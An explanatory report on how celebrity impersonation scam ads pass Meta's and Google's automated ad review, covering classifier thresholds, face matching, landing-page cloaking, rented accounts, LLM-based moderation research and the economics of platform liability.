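# Why automated ad review systems approve impersonation scam advertisements

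## How an impersonation scam ad gets from submission to approval

An impersonation scam ad is a paid advertisement that falsely presents a real person or organisation as its source or endorser to defraud people. If the person is famous, the ad is usually called celeb-bait. For example, a television presenter may seem to recommend a trading platform, or a footballer may seem to promote an online game. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, both forbid impersonation scam ads and check ads against their rules in a mostly automated process called ad review. The scam ads still get through, and most of the public evidence on why they do is about Meta.

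Scams that started on social media cost Americans a reported $2.1 billion in 2025, about eight times the 2020 figure, according to *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Investment scams, which celeb-bait ads often lead to, accounted for $1.1 billion. The total also includes romance scams, fake shops and other scams that involve no celebrity and sometimes no ad, so it doesn't show how much people lost to celeb-bait. It almost certainly understates losses to social media scams as a whole. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or to the Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation.

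### What the victim sees

The best inside view of the business comes from *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans* (Stocks, Mannering and colleagues, 2025), which drew on 1.9 terabytes of leaked files from two groups of call centres in Israel, Eastern Europe and Georgia. Staff there had talked at least 32,000 people into "investments" worth at least $275 million.

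A typical victim first sees an ad in which a familiar person appears to reveal a way to make money. The ad links to a fake news article. One such article in the leaked files carries the logo of the Canadian broadcaster CTV. In it, the actor Sandra Oh describes a secret trading platform to the talk-show host Stephen Colbert, who signs up on live television and sees profits within 20 minutes, until the "Canadian Security Commission" shuts the programme down. The article ends with step-by-step instructions for joining and a link to a registration form.

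The ad is meant to get people to enter their names and phone numbers in a form. Affiliate marketers collect these details, pass them to the call centres and earn a fee for each person who goes on to deposit money. The calls come quickly, as Swedish Television found when it had two well-known presenters fill in forms behind scam ads, some of which had used the presenters' faces. Callers soon rang offering to help them register. One gave his name as Adam Roy and said he was in London, but he was in Tallinn.

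Qurium's *The Milking*, an analysis of leaked data from this kind of fraud, reports that one in 14 people who register make a first deposit. Those who pay go to a "retention department", where the larger losses occur. An Australian man who lost $80,000 in cryptocurrency had an account manager and an online dashboard showing high returns, but was locked out when he tried to withdraw.

The middle steps vary. In a US lawsuit that American Banker described in *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*, the ads used the face of a Bank of America executive, Savita Subramanian, and allegedly led to a WhatsApp group where operators coached members to buy a Chinese penny stock. Investors say they lost more than $300 million. Other ads involve no phone call and lead to a page for entering payment details.

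Very little of the scam takes place on the advertising platform, which receives only a face, a claim and a link. The theft happens later, often over the phone, and the people who recruit the victims may have no role in it beyond collecting a commission.

The way these ads impersonate celebrities has changed more than the way they lead people to the scam. OCCRP's *Down the Bitcoin Funnel*, an earlier investigation by the same network of reporters, found fake news stories that used the singer Adele and the footballer Marcus Rashford to steer people towards dubious brokers. When Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Meta in 2022, its complaint likewise concerned ads that used the names and images of figures such as the businessman Dick Smith, with invented quotations. By March 2024 Australian authorities were warning about deepfakes, meaning video or audio that software has made or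 altered to imitate a real person. The man who lost $80,000 had watched a deepfake interview with Elon Musk. Daily Maverick (2025), reporting on the South African victims in the call-centre leak, also traced many of their losses to ads with fake celebrity endorsements. A still photograph in the older ads could be genuine, with only the endorsement false, while in the newer ones a cloned voice delivers the endorsement.

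### Opening an account and submitting the ad

To run the ad, the marketer needs an advertising account. Meta does not verify the identity of everyone who opens one, but it may ask for verification depending on where the ads will run, the advertiser's record and how prone the type of ad is to abuse. Meta (2026) reported in March that verified advertisers brought in 70% of its ad revenue, and set a target of 90% by the end of the year, with the rest coming from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. Because the target is a share of revenue, Meta could get a long way towards it by verifying its big spenders and still have many small unverified accounts. The plan also depends on Meta being able to tell a new ice cream shop from a new scam account.

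Scammers open many accounts. In a press release of 3 December, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission faulted Meta for failing to detect fake accounts set up to post scam ads in high volumes, often automatically. Meta can still contest this provisional finding.

The marketer then uploads the picture or video and the text, picks an audience, sets a budget and supplies the link. Review starts automatically before the ad runs and usually finishes within 24 hours. According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, the system relies primarily on automated tools and may examine images, video, text, targeting and the page behind the link. It also assesses the account. Meta requires advertisers to leave every part of the ad open to inspection, and its *Circumventing Systems* policy bans cloaking, which means showing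 the review system a harmless page and ordinary users a different one. If the system has already flagged the ad as a possible scam and a public figure's face may be present, it can compare that face with the figure's profile pictures, according to Meta's *Testing new ways to combat scams*.

Google's *How automation is used in content moderation* describes a similar process. AI modelled on human reviewers' decisions removes some ads itself and flags those that need more nuanced judgment for trained staff. The staff's decisions are then used to train the next version of the model.

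Human staff at Meta build and train the system and review some ads by hand, but they never see most ads. In an earlier explanation quoted by the trade publication Social Media Today, Meta said it relied more heavily on human reviewers for advertisers' requests for a second look than for the initial review. An advertiser who contested a rejection was therefore more likely to reach a human reviewer than a scam ad that the system had approved.

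Humans are doing less of the review. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta planned to cut back its outside moderators and rely on more advanced AI. This won't necessarily make detection worse. In one test mentioned in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, new large language models detected celebrity impersonation better than both the company's existing automation and its human review.

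### How a score becomes a decision

The core of automated review is a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that an ad or advertiser will break a rule. The platform chooses a threshold and acts when the probability is above it. Otherwise, the ad runs or the advertiser stays on the platform.

A false positive occurs when the platform blocks a legitimate ad or advertiser, and a false negative occurs when it allows a scam. With a given classifier, lowering the threshold generally reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both requires a better classifier or better information for it to use.

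The number of legitimate ads a platform blocks for each scam it catches depends on the base rate, the share of all submitted ads that are fraudulent. In a hypothetical example, a platform receives a million ads, of which 1%, or 10,000, are scams. At a low threshold, its classifier catches 90% of the scams and wrongly flags 1% of the 990,000 legitimate ads. The platform therefore blocks 9,000 scams and 9,900 legitimate ads, so more than half of the ads it blocks are legitimate.

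Suppose the platform raises the threshold and catches only half of the scams, but wrongly flags just one legitimate ad in 2,000. It blocks 5,000 scams and about 500 honest ads. Advertisers' complaints nearly stop, and the number of scams that get through rises from 1,000 to 5,000. If 10% of ads were scams instead of 1%, the original threshold would have looked much better, blocking 90,000 scams and 9,000 honest ads.

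A platform can also set different thresholds for different actions. It might reject an ad on moderate suspicion but ban the advertiser only when it is nearly certain. According to internal documents reported by Reuters, Meta set its threshold for a ban at 95% certainty.

### Auction and delivery

Approval only makes the ad eligible to appear. Each time there is a space to fill on someone's screen, the ad competes in an automatic auction against others aimed at the same person. According to Instagram, the ad with the highest "total value score" wins, even if another advertiser bid more. The score depends mainly on the advertiser's bid, the quality of the ad and the estimated action rate, which is a prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as visit a website.

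Celeb-bait raises an ad's estimated action rate but lowers its quality score. An ad that many people click earns a high estimated action rate, and celeb-bait uses a trusted face and a scandalous story to attract clicks. The quality score, however, takes into account sensational language and how often viewers hide the ad, and Instagram maintains that clickbait does not improve an ad's performance. It is impossible to tell from the company's description alone which effect is larger for a typical scam ad.

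Advertisers choose an audience by age, location or interests, or upload a list of contacts and ask for people who resemble them. As the ad runs, the system uses each click to help predict who else will respond. This helps fraudsters as much as legitimate advertisers. The ACCC made it central to its complaint, alleging that Meta's technology directed the scam ads to the users most likely to engage with them.

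Personalised delivery can hinder enforcement because the people best placed to recognise a fake ad may never see it. The British television presenter Ben Fogle learned of fake articles about himself from parents at his children's school and worried family friends. He asked a legal team to trace the ads, but by his account the team could not find any because they were targeted at other people.

### After the ad goes live

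Meta can re-review an approved ad and reject it at any time, and users can report it. Reports do not go straight to a person, however. For content generally, Meta uses software to prioritize human review by how severe the potential harm is, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A report that ranks low may wait indefinitely. The European Commission also provisionally concluded that Meta gave users inadequate tools for reporting scam ads.

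When Meta finds a violation, it can act against the ad or the advertiser. If it rejects only the ad, the advertiser can edit it and submit it again, and the system treats the edited version as a new ad. This is reasonable for an honest business that forgot a disclaimer, but it also gives a scammer another attempt and a hint about what the classifier flags.

Restricting or banning the advertiser is the heavier penalty, because the account can no longer advertise at all. Meta can do this for severe or repeated violations. Platforms also give accounts strikes, which can add up to further penalties. Even when Meta bars one user from advertising through a shared account, other members may still be able to use it. Meta's *Evading Enforcement* policy forbids restricted advertisers from opening new accounts, but to enforce it, Meta has to recognise the same people under new names. Fogle's lawyers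 got the fake articles taken down, but the articles soon reappeared.

Ads and ordinary posts also go through separate enforcement, even when they contain the same video. Any user can pay to "boost" a post, which creates an ad from it, and the two are then subject to overlapping but different rules. Removing one does not necessarily remove the other. *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes a deepfake of the footballer Ronaldo Nazário that promoted a gambling app. Meta disabled the ad but left the original post up despite more than 50 user reports. For posts, only Meta's specialised teams, not ordinary reviewers, could enforce the rule against posing as a famous person to defraud people.

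A celeb-bait ad can pass all these checks for two broad reasons. The classifier may give it a low score because it looks like an ordinary ad or because the incriminating page is hidden. Or the company may choose to let doubtful ads through, by setting the threshold for rejection above the score of, say, 80% that the classifier gave the scam. Both can happen on the same platform, and a user who sees the ad cannot tell which one did.

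## What automated review can and cannot detect

Automated review can approve an impersonation scam ad because the model fails to recognise evidence it has, or because it never receives the evidence. A better model can reduce the first kind of failure, but the second needs a different remedy. In celeb-bait ads, the first piece of missing evidence is whether the celebrity agreed to the endorsement.

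### Consent is not in the image

Suppose a television presenter has agreed to promote a trading app, and the ad shows her face, a quotation and a link. A scammer can copy the whole ad and change only the link. The images in the two ads are then identical, and image analysis cannot detect the presenter's contract with the advertiser, which makes the original legitimate. Meta acknowledges that such scams are hard to detect because celebrities appear in many legitimate ads and scammers design theirs to look real.

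Deepfake detection could catch a cloned voice or an altered interview, but it would miss an invented quotation beside a genuine photograph. Synthetic video is also not proof of fraud, because honest advertisers use AI to edit or generate footage, sometimes with the agreement of the celebrity shown.

A classifier therefore has to rely on circumstantial evidence. A central bank governor is unlikely to endorse a trading app, and few real endorsements promise a fixed daily profit. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) describes newer AI systems that analyze text, images and surrounding context together, including background information about the public figure. This should work well on sensational ads and worst on restrained ones in which a plausible celebrity recommends a plausible product, although a scammer who tones an ad down that far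 probably loses some clicks.

### Face matching

Meta's most specific defence against celeb-bait is facial recognition, which it began testing in October 2024. According to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams*, the company turns a public figure's own Facebook and Instagram photos into an embedding, a numerical representation of the face, and makes a new one every 12 months.

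Meta's ordinary classifiers examine each ad first. If they flag it as a possible scam that uses a public figure's image, the system compares the faces in the ad with the public figure's. If a face matches, Meta checks whether the ad is a scam and removes it only if it is. This last check is necessary because a match can't show whether the person consented to the ad, and a genuine ad with the same presenter would also match.

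The first step is the weak point, because ads that the classifiers don't flag never reach the face comparison, however famous the face. If, hypothetically, the classifiers flag 70% of celeb-bait ads, the face comparison recognises 95% of those, and the final check confirms 90% of the matches, the process catches about 60% of the ads. Perfect face recognition would raise that only to 63%, because the other losses occur before and after it. The ads missed at the first step are also likely to be the most convincing.

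Meta could compare every face in every ad, but it would have to process far more images of bystanders and sort through many legitimate celebrity ads. Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* mentions technical measures that limit how many images the company runs through facial recognition.

Coverage has other gaps. The programme protected nearly 500,000 public figures by September 2025 and more than 500,000 by February 2026, but it may still leave out a regional newsreader or a locally known doctor. Public figures in the UK and the EU have to opt in. Meta cannot use facial recognition to search for misuse of someone's image without permission, and a celebrity who has died cannot give permission. An ad that relies only on a name, a voice or a broadcaster's logo contains no face to compare.

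Meta's published results are encouraging but incomplete. In testing, Meta found that expanding facial recognition more than doubled the volume of celeb-bait ads it could detect and remove. If both systems were tested on comparable ads, the older one missed at least as many detectable ads as it caught. User reports of celeb-bait ads, as a share of all ad impressions, also fell by 22% worldwide in the first half of 2025. Face matching can't explain the whole fall, because Meta had introduced several measures by then, and reports can also fall because fakes have become harder to recognise. Meta doesn't give a false positive rate with these figures or estimate the share of celeb-bait it still misses.

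### Hidden landing pages

The clearest evidence of fraud is often on the page the ad links to, such as a fake news article with instructions for making a deposit. Cloaking hides that page from the review system. The scammer's server uses clues such as network, browser and location to classify each visitor as a likely victim or a likely review system, and sends review systems a harmless page. A scammer can also keep a harmless page up until the platform approves the ad, then replace it.

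*Cloak of Visibility*, a 2016 paper by Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, measured cloaking on Google's services and examined ten cloaking packages sold on underground forums for between $167 and $13,188. One came with a list of more than 50 million internet addresses to treat as inspectors, including those of security companies, search engines and universities. The researchers then built a detector that visited each page while posing as 11 different kinds of visitor and compared the results. The comparison was difficult because honest websites also show different pages to phones and computers, or to visitors from different countries.

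On 94,946 labelled web addresses, the detector was 95.5% accurate and wrongly flagged 0.9% of legitimate pages. When the researchers ran it on ads for search terms that attract fraud, such as luxury goods and weight-loss supplements, 4.9% of the ads used cloaking to hide their real pages from Google's crawler, the program that visits pages for inspection. The rate across all ads was presumably lower.

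More recent measurements come from phishing, in which fake websites steal passwords or card details. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) cites an analysis that found cloaking in 96.52% of 2,933 phishing kits, the ready-made packages criminals use to build such sites. Scam ads may differ, but the figure suggests that criminals no longer need special skill or money to cloak a page.

Nakano and colleagues also tested a countermeasure. Their system looks up similar past attacks, uses a language model to infer what kind of visitor the attacker probably wants, and then visits the page disguised as that visitor. Over 21 days and 32,487 suspicious addresses, the best version was 88.0% accurate and raised detection by up to 33.8% over a standard analysis system. It used 91 different disguises, which suggests why a crawler with one fixed identity fails. Each address took 16.69 seconds on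 average, so a million would take about 193 days on a single machine. A large platform could spread that work over many machines, but it would have to repeat the visits after approval to catch pages that change.

Cloaking is thus a serious obstacle, mostly because it makes the real page harder and more expensive for automated review to reach. Invernizzi and colleagues suggested comparing the crawler's copy of a page with what real users' browsers receive, since a scammer has to show the page to the people he wants to defraud. They acknowledged that the method would first have to overcome privacy concerns.

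On 26 February 2026, Meta also announced lawsuits against four groups of advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam. It accuses the Vietnamese defendant of using cloaking to get ads for heavily discounted branded goods through review. People who clicked gave their card details, received nothing and then incurred recurring charges. The other three suits concern celeb-bait. Meta alleges that two groups in Brazil used altered celebrity images and voices, or deepfakes of a prominent physician, to sell health products, and that one of them also sold courses teaching the same tactics. A company in Shenzhen allegedly used celebrities to draw people in the United States and Japan into investment groups.

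Meta also suspended the defendants' payment methods, disabled related accounts and blocked their domains. It had previously sued a seller of cloaking software who traded as LeadCloak, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising. Lawsuits can impose costs that a rejected ad does not, but they are slow, and eight defendants are few compared with the number of accounts that platforms close.

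### New, rented and hacked accounts

Google suspended 12.7 million advertiser accounts in 2023, 39.2 million in 2024 and 24.9 million in 2025, according to figures PPC Land collected. Google attributes the 2025 fall to more precise enforcement. The totals count accounts rather than people, and one fraudster can have many accounts suspended.

Platforms can treat new accounts with more suspicion. heise online's *Google blocked over 8 billion ads with AI assistance in 2025* lists account age, behaviour and campaign patterns among the signals that Google examines with its Gemini models. The added suspicion makes a new account less useful to a scammer, but it also somewhat burdens honest businesses that have just opened one.

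The same signals mislead the platform when a scammer takes over an old account, because the account keeps its good record. Gen Digital, a security company, has documented crypto scams that combined hijacked accounts with deepfake videos. Scammers can also rent accounts with good records. In February 2026, Meta sent cease-and-desist letters to eight former Meta Business Partners, firms it had once approved to work with advertisers. They had offered to restore banned accounts and had rented out access to trusted ones. In Meta's China business, more than 75% of harmful ad spending came from accounts that enjoyed partner protections, according to Fortune's (2025) summary of a Reuters investigation.

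Scammers can replace an account more easily than everything connected to it. TechRadar reported on a count of Meta ads in which ten advertisers were behind 56.1% of the scam ads, and researchers traced clusters of campaigns to shared payment systems, reused domains and nearly identical text. A platform that uses these connections to link accounts can act on the whole operation at once. It also holds records that outside researchers never see, such as login histories and card numbers. Replacing accounts therefore works much better against a system that judges each account separately than against one that looks for connections. But connections can also mislead, since an advertising agency may legitimately run many clients' campaigns from one office and one card.

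### Language models and the supply of labels

A scammer can change a headline in a minute, but older classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples, so a new kind of scam can run for some time before anyone has labelled enough of it. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes this delay at Meta. Policy staff label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Collecting a few thousand good labels usually takes several months.

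Language models shorten the wait because they can already interpret much of what an ad says. Liu and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of having it copy worked examples. With a few hundred labels, these models often matched or beat conventionally trained models that used tens of thousands. The study tested three unnamed moderation tasks at Meta, so the reduction in labels for scam ads specifically is unknown. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google likewise cut the labels needed to train models on unsafe ads by orders of magnitude, by choosing more carefully which examples to label.

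Reasoning models tend to reach a verdict in their written reasoning and then give a probability close to zero or one, even in doubtful cases, which makes it hard to set a sensible threshold. Liu and colleagues got better scores by having the model give a first answer, check specific pieces of evidence and then answer again. On one task, this raised the share of violations the model caught from 5% to 59%, with 90% of its flags correct in both cases.

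The other constraint is computing power. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for moderating 400 million ad images collected over 30 days, which were too many for a large language model to review individually. The system selected images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with a history of violations or scored highly on models that use less computing power. Removing duplicates and sampling from the rest left about 400,000 images for the language model. The system then copied each verdict to near-identical images, which doubled the number of ads it labelled as violations, and used the results to choose the next batch.

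The pipeline found roughly twice as many violations as an older model, with fewer mistakes among the ads it flagged, and helped cut views of image ads that violated the policy by more than 15%. But the policy covered sexual content, which, unlike fraud, is visible in the image. The selection step also has the same weakness as Meta's face matching. A new scam that resembles nothing already labelled and comes from a clean account may never reach the stronger model.

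Costs have fallen since then. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*, by the end of 2025 the company was reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads, a text format, when they were submitted. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* states that the company blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads, over 99% of them before anyone saw them. That percentage doesn't account for bad ads that Google failed to catch.

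Detecting scam ads also requires a model to connect several kinds of evidence. *BLM-Guard* (2026), a study of short-video ads, lists weak reasoning across sound, image and text and slow adaptation to policy changes among the main limits of existing tools. The most relevant test of this ability is *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, a paper from Meta by Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026). They had one model summarize an ad and its landing page separately, and a second model use the summaries to judge whether the page delivered what the ad promised. They trained the system on about 120,000 ads and tested it on about 2,000 whose labels specialists had corrected.

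The best version caught 93% of misleading ads but also flagged about one in five honest ads, compared with nearly half for an untrained model. Another version, trained on real honest ads and only invented misleading ones, did almost as well. A platform might therefore prepare for a new type of scam before it has caught any examples.

The reported error rates are consistent with each other only if about three-quarters of the test ads, after weighting, were misleading, so the sample probably came from ads that were already under suspicion. In ordinary traffic where 1% of ads are scams, a system with the same error rates would block about 20 honest ads for each scam it caught. The system therefore looks much more useful for rechecking suspicious ads than for screening all ads.

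Its definition of a misleading ad matters even more for celeb-bait, because the second model flags a link only if the page has a different topic, offer or intent from the ad. An ad with a fake Elon Musk interview that links to a longer fake interview would pass, because the ad and the page match on all three.

### What 310 scam campaigns had in common

Bitdefender's *Global Scam Machines* gives some idea of how much a platform could have caught with the evidence it already had. The security company's researchers analysed 310 campaigns that ran as paid ads on Meta's platforms between 9 February and 5 March 2026. They recorded more than 26,000 ad sightings, in at least 25 countries and more than 15 languages.

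Nearly all the campaigns used one of three stories. About 40% promised revelations from a celebrity's will, 35% showed a banker exposed on live television, and 25% involved a politician in a scandal. In the banker story, a journalist confronts the head of a bank, who tears off his microphone and storms out of the studio. Only the names, broadcaster and language change from country to country. Software that looks for duplicate images would miss the repetition because the faces differ. A language model that compares meaning across languages should detect it easily, and after confirming one case a platform could search for the rest, much as Qiao and colleagues applied the decision about one image to its near-copies.

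Detecting other signals required no advanced AI. Many campaigns shared tracking identifiers, the codes advertisers use to see which ad brought in a visitor. In some ads, the scammers replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same, to get past keyword filters. Ordinary software can spot a word that mixes alphabets, and honest advertisers have little reason to write one. The scammers also registered lookalike addresses for news sites, including more than ten for the Swiss newspaper *Blick*.

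Many ads showed a trusted domain in the preview but sent users who clicked to a different site. The Italian campaigns used the websites of real restaurants in Florence as cover. This cloaking may have created a clue, because even if a crawler followed the link and saw only a restaurant's website, that site would not have matched an ad about a banking scandal. Ahmed and colleagues built their system to detect this kind of mismatch.

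The study is limited evidence of what Meta should have caught. Bitdefender sells protection against scams, and its sightings are not a count of distinct ads. More importantly, the researchers did not measure how many honest ads share these signals. Legitimate advertisers also use redirects and common tracking tools, and newspapers buy ads for dramatic stories about politicians. The sample includes only ads that got through, so it can't show how many similar ads Meta blocked.

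So much repetition is still hard to explain as a purely technical failure. In a follow-up covering January to April 2026, Bitdefender tracked more than 400,000 sightings from over 12,000 campaigns in 13 Asia-Pacific countries, and again found the same fake pages, redirects and templates. If Meta had reliably blocked ads with these features, the scammers would have had good reason to change them.

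### What better models would fix

Better models should help most when the platform already has the evidence. They can recognise the same story in 15 languages, decipher disguised spelling and detect when an ad does not match its page. They also shorten the delay before a classifier can detect a new scam, but do not eliminate it.

A model can choose better disguises for the crawler that checks for cloaking, but the extra visits cost money and must continue after approval. To deal with account turnover, a platform needs to link payment, login and domain records and know who is behind an account. Identity checks provide some of that information, but their results depend heavily on how widely the platform applies them, and a verified owner can still rent out the account.

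No model can reliably infer consent from an ad, so the platform has to ask someone. It could let public figures or their agents register the endorsements they have agreed to, and hold any investment ad that shows an enrolled person's face without a registered endorsement. Meta's face matching checks only ads that already look suspicious, but under this system an enrolled face in any investment ad would trigger the check. Applying this rule to all ads would be too broad, because a newspaper can legitimately advertise an article about a politician who never agreed to appear.

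A platform can check an investment advertiser against a financial regulator's register of authorised firms without having to determine whether the celebrity in the ad consented to appear. But it must first recognise the ad as financial, which is difficult when the ad looks like celebrity news and the advertiser shows the platform's crawler a restaurant website.

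## How revenue affects the choice of threshold

A platform's classifier can only estimate whether an ad is a scam, however much evidence the platform gathers, so the choice of threshold depends partly on what each kind of mistake costs the company.

In the earlier hypothetical example of a million ads, 10,000 of them scams, a loose setting blocked 9,000 scams and 9,900 honest ads. Suppose that a strict setting blocks 6,000 scams and only 297 honest ads. About 95% of the blocked ads are then scams, but the platform approves 4,000 scams instead of 1,000. In total, it approves 12,603 more ads than at the loose setting, and about 24% of those additional ads are scams.

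Being right in 95% of all blocks is a weaker standard than being 95% certain in each case. The 6,297 ads blocked at the strict setting might include 5,000 that are 99% likely to be scams and 1,297 that are, on average, only 81% likely. If none of the weaker group reaches 95%, a platform that requires 95% certainty for each block would approve all of them, including about 1,050 scams, and would miss more than half of the 10,000 scams overall. Meta's reported threshold for banning an advertiser was based on certainty in each case.

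### The threshold that maximises profit

A simple model can show when a ban pays. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a scammer, and let the platform choose only between keeping and banning it. The other quantities are:

- R, the revenue from keeping the advertiser;
- C, the extra cost of banning an honest advertiser, such as handling the appeal or losing other customers who hear about it;
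- H, the harm to victims if the advertiser is a scammer;
- s, the share of that harm that the platform bears, through damages, fines, refunds or lost business.

If the platform keeps the advertiser, it earns R and expects to bear harm of psH, so its expected profit is R − psH. If it bans the advertiser, it earns nothing and expects to lose (1 − p)C. Banning is therefore more profitable when −(1 − p)C is greater than R − psH, which means when p is above

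p* = (R + C) / (sH + C).

Suppose R is 100, C is 200 and H is 1,000. A platform that bears all the harm (s = 1) should ban at 300/1,200, or 25%. About 24% of the ads between the loose and strict settings above were scams, so with these costs per ad, this platform would be nearly indifferent between the two settings. If a platform bears about 12% of the harm, its threshold rises to about 95%. At 10%, the harm it bears from a known scammer equals the revenue, so it never gains by banning an advertiser who might be legitimate. Below 10%, it makes more money by keeping advertisers it knows are scammers.

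The classifier is the same in all these cases. Only the platform's share of the harm has changed.

Because ads compete in an auction, R should be the change in total auction revenue, which may be well above or below what the scammer spent. When a platform bans a scammer, another advertiser usually fills the space, so the platform loses only the difference. If the replacements pay 80 of the original 100, R is 20, and a platform that bears 12% of the harm should set its ban threshold at about 69% instead of 94%. But the scammer's bids can also raise the prices other advertisers pay, and the platform loses that extra revenue too.

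### Other reasons for a high threshold

A platform that bears all the harm could also have a 95% threshold if wrongful bans are extremely expensive. With s = 1, R = 100 and H = 1,000, the formula gives 95% when C is 17,000. That is 170 times the revenue at stake, which seems implausible for a typical small advertiser. It is more plausible when the advertiser is an agency that places ads for hundreds of clients, or when one faulty rule could ban thousands of honest businesses in a day.

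The platform may also ban only advertisers it is nearly certain are scammers because it uses milder measures, such as limiting an advertiser's spending, at lower scores. Classifier scores can be inaccurate. If only 70% of advertisers with a score of 95% turn out to be scammers, a ban threshold of 95% is really a threshold of 70%.

A high threshold alone therefore does not prove bad faith. To judge the company's motives, we would need to know how much it believed wrongful bans cost, how much of the victims' losses it expected to bear, and what it did with advertisers just below the threshold.

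### Paying to investigate

A platform that is unsure whether an ad is a scam can also pay to find out. *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann and Zhang, 2023) includes this option in a model of content moderation. The platform knows only the probability that an item is harmful, and it can host the item, remove it or pay to learn whether it is harmful.

The threshold model can also include this option. Suppose a review costs K and always gives the right answer. Review is better than keeping the advertiser unchecked if p(sH − R) is greater than K, and better than an immediate ban if (1 − p)(R + C) is greater than K. It is most valuable at the threshold, where keeping and banning the advertiser have the same expected value. With the same invented figures, the most a platform should pay for one review is as follows.

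| Share of harm borne (s) | Ban threshold | Most a review is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 225 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 171 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 75 |
| 0.116 | 95% | 15 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0 |

A platform that bears little of the harm therefore sets a high threshold, which lets doubtful advertisers through. It also has little reason to pay for human reviewers, repeat visits to landing pages, identity checks or better classifiers that could settle the doubt. At s = 0.1 or less, even a perfect classifier would not increase profit, because banning an advertiser would never be more profitable than keeping it, whatever the classifier's result.

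### Users and advertisers who leave

Even a platform with no legal liability bears some of the harm if scams drive people away. With the figures above, each scammer would have to cost the platform more than 100 in future revenue before any ban would be profitable.

*The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) examines when the risk of losing revenue pushes a platform to remove harmful material. A marketplace that expects its customers to return has reason to remove sellers who cheat them. A service funded by advertising has reason to remove harmful material if viewers dislike it and advertisers do not want their brands beside it. The pressure is much weaker on a dominant social network, because a user who leaves has to persuade friends to leave too. The paper discusses counterfeits, copyright infringement and hate speech, but its argument about how hard it is to leave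 applies equally to scam ads.

Celeb-bait probably weakens the pressure further. A victim who loses money weeks after seeing the ad, and after many phone calls, may blame the caller more than the platform. Targeting also keeps many scam ads away from people who would recognise them and complain.

A platform should have a stronger incentive to stop fraud when the fraud hurts its paying customers. Mungamuru and Weis (2008), in *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets*, modelled a market of publishers, advertising networks and advertisers, and concluded that networks have an incentive to fight ad fraud aggressively. In that kind of fraud, a publisher typically fakes traffic so that advertisers pay for worthless clicks. *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug* (George Mason University, 2026) describes a later model in which tougher detection sometimes works best alongside higher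 payments to publishers, because detection is imperfect. The higher payments presumably help keep honest publishers who risk being flagged by mistake. In both models the fraud cheats the network's own customers, whereas in celeb-bait the customer is the fraudster and the victim is a user who pays the platform nothing.

How a platform earns its money can also affect how strictly it moderates. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) compares a platform funded by advertising with one funded by subscriptions. In the paper's model, users like to post but dislike reading posts more extreme than their own, so removing the most extreme users can attract moderate ones. The ad-funded platform is more likely to moderate, because it wants a large audience, but it moderates less strictly than the subscription platform. Better moderation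 technology always benefits the subscription platform, but it may not benefit the ad-funded platform because it can shrink that platform's user base.

Those results concern offensive posts, which are written by people who are also part of the audience. A platform that bans a scammer loses a paying customer but few viewers. The model is therefore useful mainly as a warning that a platform may not always want the most accurate system it can build.

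*The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) suggests that the loss of trust may come suddenly. In its model, a platform takes a fee from each transaction and labels sellers as good or bad. In the simplest version, where labeling costs nothing, the platform earns more when either honest or dishonest sellers get good labels more often, because both changes produce more trade. But if dishonest sellers get good labels too often compared with honest ones, cooperation collapses and the platform's profit falls to zero. Profit rises until that point, so the company can't use it to foresee the collapse. A real platform with locked-in users would probably decline more gradually, but it too could profit from lax screening for a long time before suffering for it.

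### What legal liability adds

A law that makes the platform compensate victims raises s directly. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (2021) describes the simplest case, strict liability, in which a platform pays a fine equal to the whole harm regardless of how careful it was. Its costs then match society's, so it chooses the best level of precaution. Strict liability works badly for disinformation because it is hard to trace a harm such as a violent event to one platform. Scam victims, however, can often identify the ad and the sum they lost, although a court would still have to decide how much blame belongs to the call centre.

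*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) presents a fuller model in which courts can hold the advertiser, the platform or both liable. Safe and harmful firms pay a platform for each contact with its users, who use the service for free and cannot refuse the contacts. Harmful firms gain more from each contact than safe firms do, but the harm to users is greater than the harmful firms' gain. The platform charges every firm the same price and decides how much to spend on auditing, which catches some of the harmful firms.

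If courts can make harmful firms pay enough for the damage they cause, advertising becomes less attractive to them than to safe firms. The platform can then charge a price that only safe firms will pay, and if firm liability is high enough, it chooses to do so even when it has no liability itself. This doesn't work against a call centre that uses false names and keeps its money abroad. Such a firm pays almost no damages and gains more from each contact than an honest advertiser does, so a higher price drives out honest advertisers first. The only remaining remedy is auditing, which a platform with no liability doesn't do because it earns the same price from a scammer as from anyone else.

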